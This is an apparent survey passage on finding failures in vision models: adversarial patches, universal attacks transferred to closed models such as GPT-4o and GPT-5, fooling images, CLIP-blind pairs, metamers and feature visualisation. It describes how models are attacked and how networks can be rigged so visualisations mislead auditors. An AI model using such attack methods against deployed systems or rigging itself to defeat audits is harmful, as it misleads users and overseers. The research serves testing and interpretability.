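The transformations are random rotations and changes of scale. Each step of the search uses new combinations, so the patch cannot depend on one background or viewing angle. Brown and colleagues printed a patch made for the label "toaster" and put it on a table beside a banana. VGG16 had classified the scene as "banana" with 97% confidence before the patch was added, and afterward classified it as "toaster" with 99% confidence.

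As a control, Brown and colleagues pasted in a picture of a real toaster. It was much less effective than the optimised patch, so the patch's success does not show that toasters in ordinary kitchens hide bananas from the classifier. They think the patch works because each picture gets only one label, which trains a network to pick out the most conspicuous item. If so, the patch is more conspicuous to the network than any real object.

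### Images of nothing

A search can also start without a photograph. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, evolved images from scratch for each of ImageNet's 1,000 labels. Their program keeps the best image so far for each label, alters one of them at random and measures the classifier's confidence in every label. The new image replaces the stored one for any label on which it scores higher. This method needs only black-box access to the classifier.

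When the program altered pixels one by one, the images looked like television static. After 20,000 rounds, AlexNet's median confidence in them was only 21.59%, although it was at least 99% confident for 45 labels. When a small network computed each pixel's colour from its position, the images had stripes, curves and symmetry, and median confidence reached 88.11% after 5,000 rounds. People still could not recognise the objects. The drawing method could produce recognisable pictures, since people had used it to breed them on a public website. But the objective did not require recognisable pictures, because any feature that separates a label from the other 999 raises the score.

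The "baseball" image had red stitching on white but no ball. Many images repeated one element many times, and removing some of the copies often lowered the classifier's confidence slightly. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that the network had learned parts of objects better than their overall structure. This is a hypothesis in words that a tester could check with photographs of red stitching on white cloth.

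### Vision-language models

The classifiers in these experiments are old, but newer models have similar weaknesses. Someone without access to a model's weights can optimise a pattern on public models, called surrogates, then try it on the closed model. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) made single patterns that each caused errors across different datasets, tasks and versions of CLIP. The patterns transferred better when more surrogates were available to the search. A weakness in CLIP's image encoder can also affect the vision-language models built on it. *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) combines a fixed image pattern with a fixed word substitution, so that models not used to develop the attack match pictures with the wrong texts.

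Patterns can also steer closed models towards a chosen answer. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for one pattern that makes a model identify the same target in any picture. On new pictures, their method improved on the best earlier universal method's success rate by 23.7% on GPT-4o and 19.9% on Gemini 2.0, though newer models have since replaced both models.

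*Adversarial Confusion Attack* (2025) needs no target and no correct answer. It maximises the model's uncertainty about the next word of its reply,

H = −Σ p(w | x) · log p(w | x),

where the sum runs over all words w that could come next. Images optimised on public models led GPT-5 to describe suburban houses in one case and a detailed map of central Europe in another, though neither was there. For one image, OpenAI's o3 reported a subway car while Gemini correctly reported noise. These are modern relatives of the fooling images, with a whole invented scene in place of a wrong label.

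Patches also still work. *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (2026) tested one for infrared cameras. CLIP labelled people with the patch in view as zebras, giraffes, elephants or frisbees, in one case with 92.7% confidence. The search had only pushed the image's embedding away from those of ordinary pictures of people, without aiming at any animal or object. A report of this failure should therefore say that the model misses people who carry the patch, since which wrong label it gives is incidental.

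### Why the patterns resist naming

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that many adversarial patterns consist of features that help to classify ordinary photographs but that people cannot see. Take two labels, written as y = +1 and y = −1, and let f(x) measure how strongly image x shows some feature. The feature is useful if

average of y · f(x) > 0.

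It is robust if it stays useful after the worst small change δ that the size limit allows:

average of [the lowest y · f(x + δ) over all allowed δ] > 0.

A feature can be useful for classification but fragile. Ordinary training rewards any useful feature, so a classifier will learn the fragile ones too.

To find out whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. They gave each photograph a random new label and altered it slightly until a standard classifier assigned it that label. A photograph labelled "cat" might still look exactly like a dog. They then trained a new classifier on these images alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with their true labels. It was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a classifier trained normally. Since the slight alterations were nearly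 all that connected the training images to their new labels, they must have contained features that also occur in real photographs of those categories.

A second version of the experiment addresses the objection that the alterations might have added slight visible traces of a cat. Every photograph in a category gets the same wrong label. If all the dogs are labelled "cat", a classifier that learns what dogs look like will call real dogs cats, so learning visible features lowers the test score. The new classifier still got 43.7% right.

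People cannot name failures that depend on such features, because they cannot see the features at all. The experiment also suggests that adversarial examples transfer between models because models trained on similar photographs learn similar fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on relabelled images made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from those images.

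Some adversarial examples have another cause. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge a set of adversarial examples built so that no classifier can learn anything useful from it. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots in a particular set of weights.

### What people can see in adversarial images

If people could work out why an adversarial image fools a model, they could describe the failure in words. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested whether people can guess the model's answer. In the first of eight experiments, about 200 people saw 48 of the fooling images made by Nguyen and colleagues. For each image, they had to pick the classifier's label from a pair in which the other label was taken at random from the remaining 47 images. They were right 74% of the time, compared with 50% expected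 by chance.

Zhou and Firestone reported that 88% of participants did better than chance when all 48 labels were on the screen at once. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and showed that two matches out of 48 were enough to count as better than chance. On average, participants matched the classifier on about 10% of images, compared with 2% expected from guessing. A few images accounted for much of the result, including one labelled "chain-link fence" that looked like a chain-link fence.

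Dujmović and colleagues then made the wrong labels harder to rule out. For a glowing orange curve that the classifier labelled "volcano", the other options were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", all of which can contain a glowing orange shape. Across ten images with four labels each, people agreed with the classifier 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, compared with 49.8% when the wrong labels were chosen at random. People apparently notice a colour or a shape and rule out the labels that don't fit. That may be enough to write a rough hypothesis, such as "glowing orange curves", but it does not explain why the classifier preferred "volcano" to "table lamp".

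These images all have patterns that people can see. Veerabadran and colleagues tested changes that look like faint noise. In one of their experiments, people saw two versions of the same photograph, one altered to push networks towards, say, "cat" and the other towards "truck". They had unlimited time to choose the one that looked more like a cat. With changes of 2 levels, they chose the version the networks would choose on 52% of trials. A network not used to make the images did so on 85.3%.

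The effect on people is real, since it appeared in several experiments with nearly 400 participants each. But it is far too small to help anyone describe a failure. A rate of 52% would be two standard errors above chance only after about 2,500 independent trials.

### What a find tells a developer

A gradient search will find an error close to almost any photograph if the model has not been specially trained to resist it. A search that succeeds on 99% of photographs of flies on flowers will probably do as well on flies on leaves, so its success is not evidence that flowers cause the errors. The developer learns only that the model is not robust. That matters if someone may attack the system, but it does not identify a group of ordinary photographs that the model gets wrong. Zhou and Firestone also note that a small rotation or change of scale usually restores the original label.

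The evidence for a recurring weakness is stronger when the same pattern causes errors on photographs that the search never used, and causes many more than random noise of the same size. The textures of Co and colleagues pass both tests. Whether they matter in ordinary use depends on how often something similar reaches the camera. Their texture raised Inception v3's error rate from 22.3% to 73.2%. If one photograph in a thousand contained something equivalent, the extra errors would come to

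0.001 × (0.732 − 0.223) ≈ 0.0005,

or about five in every 10,000 photographs. If no photograph did, there would be none. Pictures taken through netting, blinds or mesh would be a reasonable test, although a cat behind a window screen makes "window screen" a defensible label. Searching the inputs of an image generator reduces this uncertainty, because the images look more like photographs from the start.

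A developer can also test a failure image on a second copy of the model, trained on the same data from different starting weights. Nguyen and colleagues found that some images fooled both copies with at least 99.99% confidence, while others fooled only the copy they had been evolved on. An error that both copies make probably comes from the data or the training method, so retraining alone is unlikely to remove it. An error that only one copy makes may disappear at the next training run, but the retrained model will probably make new errors.

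Textures can also help find groups of ordinary photographs on which a model is weak. For each photograph, Co and colleagues measured the share of textures that led to a wrong label. Many photographs were mislabeled with nearly every texture, and many others with almost none. The photographs most sensitive to Perlin noise were largely the same ones most sensitive to Gabor noise, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.92. A tester could remove the photographs that the model mislabels even without a texture, then look for something that the most sensitive remaining ones have in common.

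## Searching embeddings: images a model wrongly treats as the same

Vision models can give nearly the same embedding to two images that people can immediately tell apart. This is the reverse of an adversarial pattern, which changes a model's answer without changing anything people notice. Models are often right to ignore a difference. For example, a classifier should give a fly the same label in sun and in shade, which researchers call an invariance. An invariance becomes a fault when the difference matters to the task. If a model can't distinguish a fly facing left from one facing right, it will answer "Which way is the fly facing?" the same way for both photographs, so at least one answer must be wrong.

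Researchers can find images that a model wrongly treats as the same by searching existing photographs for pairs with suspiciously similar embeddings, or by making a new image whose embedding matches a photograph's.

### Mining pairs of photographs

The usual measure for comparing two embeddings a and b is their cosine similarity,

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ · ‖b‖),

which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) describes a search for "CLIP-blind pairs", photographs that look different but have almost the same CLIP embedding. High similarity alone proves nothing, because near-duplicates should have similar embeddings. The researchers therefore did what MultiMon does for sentences and brought in a second model, DINOv2, to measure how different two photographs look. DINOv2 learned from images without any captions. They took photographs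 from ImageNet and from LAION-Aesthetics, a collection of web images, and kept a pair only if its similarity was above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2.

Suppose an embedding has only three numbers, to keep the arithmetic short. CLIP gives (1, 2, 2) for an image of a fly facing left and (1, 2, 3) for one of a fly facing right, so their similarity is 11 / (3 × √14) ≈ 0.98. DINOv2 gives (1, 2, 2) and (2, −1, 2) for the same two images, so their similarity is 4 / (3 × 3) ≈ 0.44. The rule keeps this pair and rejects two other invented pairs.

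| Pair | CLIP | DINOv2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly facing left, fly facing right | 0.98 | 0.44 | kept |
| Fly on a flower, beetle on the same flower | 0.81 | 0.42 | rejected, because CLIP separates them |
| Fly with left wing on top, fly with right wing on top | 0.99 | 0.93 | rejected, because DINOv2 doesn't separate them |

The wings are a real difference, but the rule misses the pair because CLIP and DINOv2 both give the two images similar embeddings. Raising the DINOv2 limit to 0.95 would include the pair, but also many near-duplicates. A different reference model might separate the two images, but it would miss other differences. Searching for disagreement between two classifiers similarly misses the errors they share.

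CLIP is trained to compare images with texts, never with other images, so some researchers have suspected that its image-to-image similarities are unreliable. *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* (2026) disputes this. It finds almost identical distributions of similarity in SigLIP, which, like CLIP, was trained only on image-text pairs, and SigLIP 2, whose training included comparisons between images. Even so, the 0.95 cut-off is a choice, and a similarity of 0.95 can mean something different in another model.

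### From pairs to questions

The researchers compared the pictures in each pair by eye, picked out the detail that CLIP had missed and wrote a two-option question about it, such as "Is the dog facing left or right?" The resulting benchmark, MMVP, has 150 pairs and 300 questions. A model sees one picture at a time and earns a point only if it answers correctly for both pictures in a pair, so random guessing scores 25%. A model that gives the same answer for both pictures gets half the questions right but scores zero.

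Four volunteers answered 95.7% of the questions correctly on average. Each wrong answer can make at most one pair wrong, so they got at least 91.4% of the pairs right. GPT-4V, then OpenAI's leading vision-language model, got 38.7% of the pairs right. Every other model except Google's Gemini scored below 25%. Swapping the order of the two options only raised GPT-4V's score to 40.3%, so a preference for the first or second option explains little of the result. The researchers selected the pairs for being difficult, so these scores do not estimate error rates on ordinary photographs.

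The search used no descriptions, but a pair could enter the benchmark only if someone could turn the difference between its images into a clear question. This excludes differences that people can see but cannot name. To group the failures, the researchers gave GPT-4 the questions and answer options, without the photographs. It named nine patterns: orientation, the presence of specific features, state or condition, counting, position, colour, physical structure, text and viewpoint. Checking whether those names are accurate requires new images.

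A companion benchmark, MMVP-VLM, has 15 pairs for each pattern and asks CLIP-type models to match two captions to two pictures. Ten such models scored between 19.3% and 39.3%. The researchers concluded that larger networks and more training data helped with only two patterns, colour and state. That conclusion rests on very few pairs. OpenAI's CLIP matched 8 of the 15 colour pairs at one image resolution and 3 at a higher one. *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* (2026) warns against interpreting individual pattern scores, because one pair changes a score by 6.67 percentage points. The averages over all 135 pairs are steadier, but low for every model.

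Newer CLIP models have not improved much on that average. In October 2026, *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* reported 24.2% for a medium-sized CLIP after further training, compared with the 19.3% reported in 2024 for OpenAI's original model of that size. It also cites higher reported scores for methods that use image generators.

Vision-language models do better on the original benchmark. Li, Koh and Du (2024), in *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*, measured 50.0% for LLaMA-3-V and 36.0% for LLaVA-1.5, two open models that use CLIP's image encoder. They reworded the questions as statements and compared the probabilities of "yes", so their figures are not directly comparable with the original ones, such as 24.7% for LLaVA-1.5. Researchers still use the benchmark and its pair rule, for example in *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations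 in VLMs* (2026) and *ESC* (2026). The vision-language models scored here date from 2023 and 2024, so their results are a poor guide to the strongest models of late 2026.

### Whether a close pair causes a wrong answer

*Eyes Wide Shut?* presents evidence that CLIP's blind spots carry over to the vision-language models built on it. Across the nine patterns, CLIP's scores had a correlation of 0.87 with those of LLaVA-1.5 and 0.71 with those of InstructBLIP, both of which are built on CLIP. The correlation with GPT-4V's scores was 0.31. But nine patterns are a small sample, and some may be harder for any model.

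Changing the encoder is a more direct test. The researchers trained versions of LLaVA, the predecessor of LLaVA-1.5, on mixtures of CLIP and DINOv2 features. With CLIP alone, LLaVA got 5.5% of the MMVP pairs right. With 75% DINOv2 it got 18.7%, but its instruction-following score fell from 81.8 to 75.8. Feeding in both sets of features side by side raised the MMVP score to 16.7% without that loss. Increasing the image resolution alone raised it only to 6.0%.

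DINOv2 has an unfair advantage here because the researchers chose pairs that are far apart in its embeddings. They therefore also tested MAE, an encoder they hadn't used to select the pairs. MAE raised LLaVA-1.5's score from 24.7% to 27.3%, and DINOv2 raised it to 28.0%. On 150 pairs, those gains are four and five more correct pairs. The encoder clearly matters for the older LLaVA, but the evidence for LLaVA-1.5 is weak.

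Li and colleagues found a task on which CLIP fails but a model using the same image encoder succeeds. A model must choose the correct caption for each photograph in a pair, such as one with a mug to the left of a plate and one with the mug to the right. CLIP chose correctly for 49.0% of single images but got both images correct in only 1.9% of pairs, as expected from a model that mostly picks the same caption for both. LLaVA-1.5 got 93.2% of the pairs correct, although its training left the CLIP encoder's weights unchanged.

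The explanation is that CLIP compares the text with a single list of numbers summarising the whole picture, while LLaVA-1.5 reads 576 lists that the same encoder produces for separate patches of the picture. When Li and colleagues trained a version of LLaVA-1.5 on the summary alone, it got 8.7% of the left-right pairs right, compared with 68.9% for a version trained in the same way on the patches. The summary had mostly lost the position of the mug, which the patches still held. Even when given the patches and information about their order, CLIP got only 22.3% right, below the 25% expected from guessing.

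Similarity above 0.95 also leaves room for differences within the summary itself. If two embeddings have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.95, the distance between them is

√(2 − 2 × 0.95) ≈ 0.32,

or nearly a third of the length of either. A later network can learn to amplify such a difference. A close pair is therefore a good place to look for a failure, but the tester still has to put the question to the complete system.

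A model may also answer wrongly about a close pair for reasons unrelated to its encoder. In *Difficult Task Yes but Simple Task No*, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2024) collected pairs with CLIP similarities between 0.96 and 0.99, wrote yes/no questions about the differences, and kept images on which GPT-4V was likely to fail. They then asked several models to describe the same detail in their own words. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 50.5% of the yes/no questions correctly but gave a correct description for 76.2% of the images. When its yes/no answer was wrong, its description was right 70% of the time. Asking for the description first raised its yes/no score to 64.4%.

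So the information had often reached the language model, which then failed to use it. The test somewhat exaggerates the gap, because the correct answer to every yes/no question was "no". A model that tends to agree with whatever a question suggests would do badly even with perfect vision. To separate the two causes, a tester can also ask for a description and include questions whose correct answer is "yes".

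### Making metamers

Mining can return only photographs that are already in the collection. The second method makes a new image, a metamer. Starting from random noise, it changes the pixels of x′ along the gradient until one layer's activations, f(x′), match those of a reference photograph x. The quantity it minimises is

‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖.

In a network where each layer takes input only from the one before it, two images that match at one layer also match at every later layer and get the same final label. This is a stronger guarantee than a mined pair gives.

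Every classifier has metamers, because it condenses a long list of numbers into a short one. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks*, count them for networks that process graphs, and the same algebra applies to images. If an input has d numbers and small changes can affect a layer in only r independent ways, then d − r independent directions of change leave the layer as it was. ResNet-50's embedding has 2,048 numbers, so for an image of 224 by 224 pixels there are at least

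150,528 − 2,048 = 148,480

such directions. Human vision discards information too. Lights with different mixtures of wavelengths can look identical, and the word "metamer" comes from the study of colour. What matters is whether the model discards something that people need in order to recognise the object.

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues tested this in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), using five ImageNet classifiers and later five more trained on larger collections. They made metamers from early, middle and late layers. About 20 people per experiment saw each image briefly and chose one of 16 categories. People could recognise metamers from early layers, which looked much like the original photographs, but many from late layers looked like noise. Recognition fell from layer to layer until it was close to the 6% expected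 from guessing, while the classifiers still gave the original labels.

A poor match would make this result meaningless, so Feather and colleagues accepted a metamer only if its activations matched the reference image's far more closely than those of two random photographs match each other, and if the model gave the metamer and the reference the same label. Neither training with labels nor reliance on texture explained the problem, since it also appeared in models trained without labels and in models trained to rely less on texture. Training on adversarial examples made the metamers easier for people to recognise, but training on random noise of the same size did not. Even then, people recognised metamers from the late layers of adversarially trained models less well than photographs.

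Other classifiers mostly failed to recognise the late-layer metamers of a standard ResNet-50. Across 219 layers of various models, the metamers people recognised best were also the ones other models recognised best. Feather and colleagues infer that much of what a model ignores is specific to that model. A tester who finds a metamer in one model should therefore not expect other models to share the fault.

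### How much the starting noise matters

A simplified case shows why late-layer metamers look like noise. Suppose the layer computes only weighted sums of the pixel values. Gradient descent then changes the starting noise in the r directions that affect the layer and leaves the others unchanged. With r = 2,048, the finished image matches the reference in about 1.4% of its directions and keeps the original noise in the rest. The reference photograph and many recognisable variants of it would also produce the same layer output, but a search that starts from noise stops long before it reaches them.

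Real networks are more complicated, but they also leave the optimiser many solutions to choose from. Feather and colleagues acknowledge that their search may not sample a model's metamers evenly. They argue that the basic result holds anyway, and they are right, because a single well-matched image that people cannot recognise shows that the model is insensitive to something people need. Uneven sampling could still distort comparisons between models if the optimiser finds noisy solutions more easily for some models than for others.

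Some evidence suggests that the starting point doesn't fully explain why people can't recognise the metamers. Humans still recognised them poorly when Feather and colleagues tried other optimisation procedures. Adding a preference for smooth images helped, but less than adversarial training did. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (Lukas, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) started from almost uniform grey instead of strong noise, and its late-layer metamers for single models were still unrecognisable.

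None of these checks shows that the fault matters for ordinary photographs. A camera will almost never produce the noise in a metamer. Mined pairs are better evidence on this point because both images already exist.

### Ensembles, human feedback and searches without gradients

If much of what a model ignores is specific to that model, matching several models at once should remove those peculiarities. Lukas and colleagues did this by taking ten optimisation steps on one model, ten on the next, and so on for 40,000 steps. Matching four convolutional networks, which analyse an image by combining small neighbouring regions, produced recognisable metamers even from late layers. On average, classifiers recognised 41.9% of the late-layer images, compared with less than 20% in most earlier experiments.

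By contrast, an ensemble of adversarially trained transformers, which can relate distant parts of an image directly, produced natural-looking images that other models often failed to recognise. But Lukas and colleagues did not test people. Their recognition scores come from about 25 other classifiers, which can misread an image that is clear to a person. Feather and colleagues found that models and people tend to agree about metamers, but they did not test ensembles like this one.

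An ensemble narrows the search to differences that all its members ignore, so it is more useful for finding shared faults than faults in one particular model. An ensemble metamer that people clearly saw as a different object would be a strong lead, because switching to another model in the group would not fix the problem.

*MAME* (Kamao, Ono and colleagues, 2026) searches for the smallest change to a photograph that people notice. It changes the photograph in directions taken from three layers of an adversarially trained ResNet-50. A participant sees the original and the changed version in random order, then a third picture that repeats one of them, and says which one it repeats. The system uses the answers to adjust the size of the next change.

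People were less sensitive to changes based on the early layer than to those based on the late one. Kamao and colleagues take this as a sign that the model matches human vision less well in its early processing. Metamers show which differences the model ignores, whereas MAME maps the ones people fail to see, so this result need not contradict the finding that metamers go wrong in late layers. MAME summarizes each layer in a way that discards where things are in the picture, so as it stands it would not find the two flies facing opposite ways. Its method of adjusting images to people's answers could be adapted to find such pairs.

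Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, search for the largest change that a model tolerates. Their method, Stretch-and-Squeeze or SnS, begins with an image x* that strongly activates one unit u, such as the output for "cup". It then looks for images x that

maximise ‖f(x) − f(x*)‖ and minimise |u(x) − u(x*)|,

where f gives either the pixel values or the activations of a chosen earlier layer. These goals conflict, so SnS favours images that no other candidate beats on both. It changes the 4,096 input numbers of an image generator by an evolutionary procedure and needs no gradients. When f is just the pixels and u is an output score, a tester could run it without access to the model's weights.

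The match is looser than for a metamer. In a test on 77 outputs of an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the changed images lowered the unit's activation by 34% on average. They also differed more from x* in pixel values than two ImageNet photographs typically differ from each other.

Twenty-five people then sorted SnS images into 12 categories. For the adversarially trained network, the images became harder to recognise as the search stretched representations in deeper layers. For the standard network, they became easier. Metamers of standard networks, by contrast, become harder to recognise with depth. Tausani and colleagues point out that a metamer stays as close as possible to the reference in the chosen layer, while SnS moves as far from it as possible, so "deeper" means something different in each experiment. The image generator also keeps SnS images from turning into noise, as many metamers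 do. Claims that a model's late layers are more or less like human vision therefore need to specify which search produced them.

Stretching the pixels mainly changed brightness and contrast, stretching a middle layer changed texture and colour, and stretching a late layer changed the viewpoint or the number of objects. Tausani and colleagues call these descriptions approximate, because the changes are "too rich and complex to be readily captured by a textual description". From a few tens of measurements, a simple classifier could identify which layer the search had stretched. It was nearly always right for the standard network and more than 80% right for the adversarially trained one, compared with 33% for guessing. Nobody tested how well people could separate the groups using the short descriptions.

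## Visualising neurons, and a test on planted faults

Feature visualisation searches for the image that produces the strongest possible response from one neuron or direction, whereas a metamer reproduces the response to an existing photograph. Each neuron in a classifier outputs a number. The last layer has one neuron per label, and its output is that label's score before the scores are converted to probabilities. If the image that most strongly activates the "bee" neuron contains petals, that may help explain why the classifier labels flies on flowers as bees.

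### Activation maximisation

The usual method, activation maximisation, starts from random noise and repeats one step:

x ← x + η · (gradient of hⱼ at x),

where hⱼ(x) is the activation of neuron j and η is a small step size. The weights stay fixed and only the image changes. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, took 1,000 such steps for every image.

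To visualise a label, it is better to maximise its score than its probability. Suppose a classifier has only two labels, "bee" and "fly", and gives both a score of 2, so each has a probability of 50%. Raising the "bee" score to 7 makes "bee" 99.3% likely, but so does lowering the "fly" score to −3. A search that maximises the probability of "bee" may therefore remove anything that looks like a fly without making the image look more like a bee. *Feature Visualization* (2017), a widely used guide to these methods, reports that maximising scores gives better images, though another possible reason is that probabilities are harder to optimise.

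A tester could also look up the photographs that activate the neuron most. But bees in photographs often sit on flowers, so the top photographs would show flowers even if the neuron responded only to bees. In an optimised image, petals should appear only if they raise the activation.

### Why the raw result is noise, and what each remedy assumes

Without restrictions, the search produces fine, static-like patterns, partly because many small changes add up, as they do in adversarial noise. Network design also contributes, because many networks shrink the image by skipping positions or merging neighbouring ones, which leaves a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. Researchers do not fully understand the other causes.

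Most remedies push the search towards natural-looking images. Each relies on an assumption about natural images, so it can hide features that the neuron responds to but that don't fit the assumption.

Smoothing penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, or blurs the image after every step. Colours change abruptly at the edges of objects, so smoothing suppresses real edges along with the noise.

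Another remedy is to shift, rotate or rescale the image at random before each step, which in effect maximises the average of hⱼ(τ(x)) over many transformations τ. The assumption is that real features survive small movements and noise does not. Deeper networks need more and larger transformations.

Fourier methods describe the image as a sum of waves, which are striped patterns of different widths and directions. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which sets where its stripes fall. The search adjusts the waves instead of the pixels and amplifies the broad ones, on the assumption that they carry most of a natural image. Fine patterns can still build up if the gradient keeps pointing towards them. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, found this build-up in newer networks.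 Across ImageNet's 1,000 labels, Fourier visualisations of a vision transformer have far more energy in fine waves than photographs do.

Their own method, MACO, fixes every wave's magnitude at its average over a set of photographs and searches only the phases φ:

x = inverse Fourier transform of (r · e^(iφ)), with r fixed.

The reasoning is that people recognise objects mainly by phase. Six other classifiers gave the intended label to 82% to 97% of the images MACO made for a ResNet, compared with 20% to 64% of the Fourier images. In a study, 174 people saw two copies of a photograph with different parts covered and judged which copy would activate a label's neuron more. MACO's images helped them significantly more than the Fourier images, which made no significant difference compared with showing no images.

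Fel and colleagues warn that a visualisation may have to depart from natural magnitudes to show a spurious feature, the kind a search for failures is meant to find. The striped Gabor textures that fooled ImageNet classifiers are probably an example. Evenly spaced stripes put most of their energy into one wavelength, so MACO cannot produce an image covered in them.

VITAL, from Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, stops maximising the activation. It makes the image's activations in several layers follow the same distribution as those of reference photographs. For each channel, a set of neurons that look for the same feature at every position, it sorts the activations from both sources and penalises the squared differences between values of equal rank. Suppose a channel covers four positions and a reference photograph gives 0, 0, 1 and 6. An image that repeats the feature everywhere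 gives 6, 6, 6 and 6, and the penalty is

(36 + 36 + 25 + 0) / 4 = 24.25.

An image that gives 0, 6, 0 and 1 is not penalised, because the feature may appear anywhere but only as often as in the photograph. To keep out backgrounds that merely appear alongside the feature, VITAL can also weight each activation by its contribution to the neuron under study.

CLIP picked the right label for 66.6% of the images VITAL made for ResNet-50's labels and 12.9% of MACO's, compared with 69.1% of photographs. In a study with 58 people, written descriptions of VITAL's images also came closer to the true label than descriptions of other methods' images. But VITAL relies on the reference photographs to show what matters to the classifier. If a classifier calls anything with a fork in it a cicada, and the references are ordinary photographs of cicadas, VITAL will steer its images away from forks.

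Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, object to reducing a neuron to one extreme image. They instead sample many images, with probability proportional to

p(x) · exp(β · s(x)),

where p(x) is how probable x is as a natural image, s(x) is the activation and β sets how strongly activation counts. With β = 1, an image whose activation is higher by 3 becomes about 20 times as likely, relative to its natural probability. They prove that no other distribution with the same average activation stays closer to natural images, by a standard measure. In practice a diffusion generator stands in for p(x), much as DiG-IN uses one to make images for neurons, so some of what appears may come from the generator.

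The older remedies are still in use. *SALVE* (2025) combines smoothing with random transformations, and *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses MACO as a step towards written explanations.

### How a visualisation can mislead

A clear picture can still be wrong about the neuron. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks whose visualisations have nothing to do with their behaviour on photographs. One design adds a small circuit to a classifier. Let F be the activation of a neuron that responds to feathers, D that of one that responds to donuts, and E the output of a detector that gives 1 for a photograph and 0 for a visualisation in progress. With a large constant k, the circuit computes

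A = max(0, D − k·E) + max(0, F − k·(1 − E)).

On a photograph, the first term is zero, so A equals F. During visualisation, the second term is zero, so A equals D, and the search produces a donut for a neuron that responds to feathers in every photograph. The detector's task is easy because visualisations start from noise and never look like photographs, and it was right 99.49% of the time. Geirhos and colleagues fitted such circuits to the whole last layer of Inception-V1, an older ImageNet classifier, and scrambled every visualisation. The network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

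A second design needs no detector. It adds units that stay inactive on natural images and switch on only at the much higher activations that visualisations reach. With these added, the visualisations of all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 looked nearly the same, and the network's accuracy did not change. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that a regulator cannot rely on feature visualisation to audit a model that someone else trained.

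Visualisations can be unrepresentative even when nobody has tampered with the network. Geirhos and colleagues compared how Inception-V1 processes photographs and visualisations of the same label. In each layer, they correlated the activations from the two sources and rescaled the result, so that 1 meant as similar as two photographs with the same label and 0 meant as similar as two with different labels. The visualisations scored about 0 through the first two thirds of the layers. In those layers, a visualisation of "cat" produced activations no closer to a cat photograph's than an aeroplane photograph's would be. Similarity rose only in the last third.

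The check covered one network and the 2017 Fourier method. VITAL might score better, but this would be partly because it optimises the activations in some of the layers that the check compares.

Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on what any such picture can guarantee. Suppose a tester knows which images give a neuron its highest and lowest activations, and knows both values. If the tester guesses the midpoint for every other image, each guess is off by at most half the range. If the tester knows nothing else about the network, no method of interpreting the two images can guarantee a smaller error.

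The inputs that minimise and maximise a neuron's output do not show how it responds to other inputs. For example, two neurons might each take a single input x between 0 and 1. One stays near 0 until x = 0.99 and then rises to 1. The other rises to 0.99 by x = 0.01 and then slowly to 1. Both have their minimum at x = 0 and their maximum at x = 1, so they have the same visualisation, but at x = 0.5 one gives about 0 and the other about 0.99. Similarly, a picture of a bee on a flower cannot show whether the neuron would respond to the flower alone.

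The theorem concerns the worst case and predictions about every image. A search for failures needs less, because one visualisation that suggests a flower is enough to justify testing flowers. Geirhos and colleagues likewise recommend using visualisations to explore and other evidence to confirm. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) proposes confirming a description of a neuron by constructing images that fit the description and measuring whether the activation changes as predicted.

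### Patches that suggest a hypothesis

*Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (Casper, Nadeau and colleagues, 2021) applied a similar test to adversarial patches. An ordinary patch search changes pixels and usually produces patterns that are hard to describe. Casper and colleagues instead changed the internal activations of BigGAN, an image generator, so that the patch contained object-like forms. They used the ordinary patch objective with an added penalty for rough texture.

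Optional terms "disguise" the patch by rewarding it for looking realistic and like some definite object, but not like the target label.

Researchers searched for patches that make a ResNet-50 label bees as flies. The patches they found contained coloured circles, which suggested a traffic light. When they pasted a photograph of a traffic light into a picture of a bee, the classifier went from 55% confidence in "bee" to 97% in "fly". A patch may work through some pattern that people overlook, but a real traffic light is unlikely to contain the same pattern, so the result supports describing the failure as "bee plus coloured lights".

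The search takes the starting photographs into account, which plain feature visualisation does not. Indian and African elephants look very similar, and a visualisation of the "African elephant" neuron gave no useful hint about what would turn one label into the other, but patches optimised on photographs of Indian elephants did. The evidence is still at the proof-of-concept stage. For most of the confusions they studied, the researchers tried up to ten natural images and show the six photographs out of 50 on which confidence in the wrong label rose most.

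### SNAFUE: replacing a synthetic patch with natural ones

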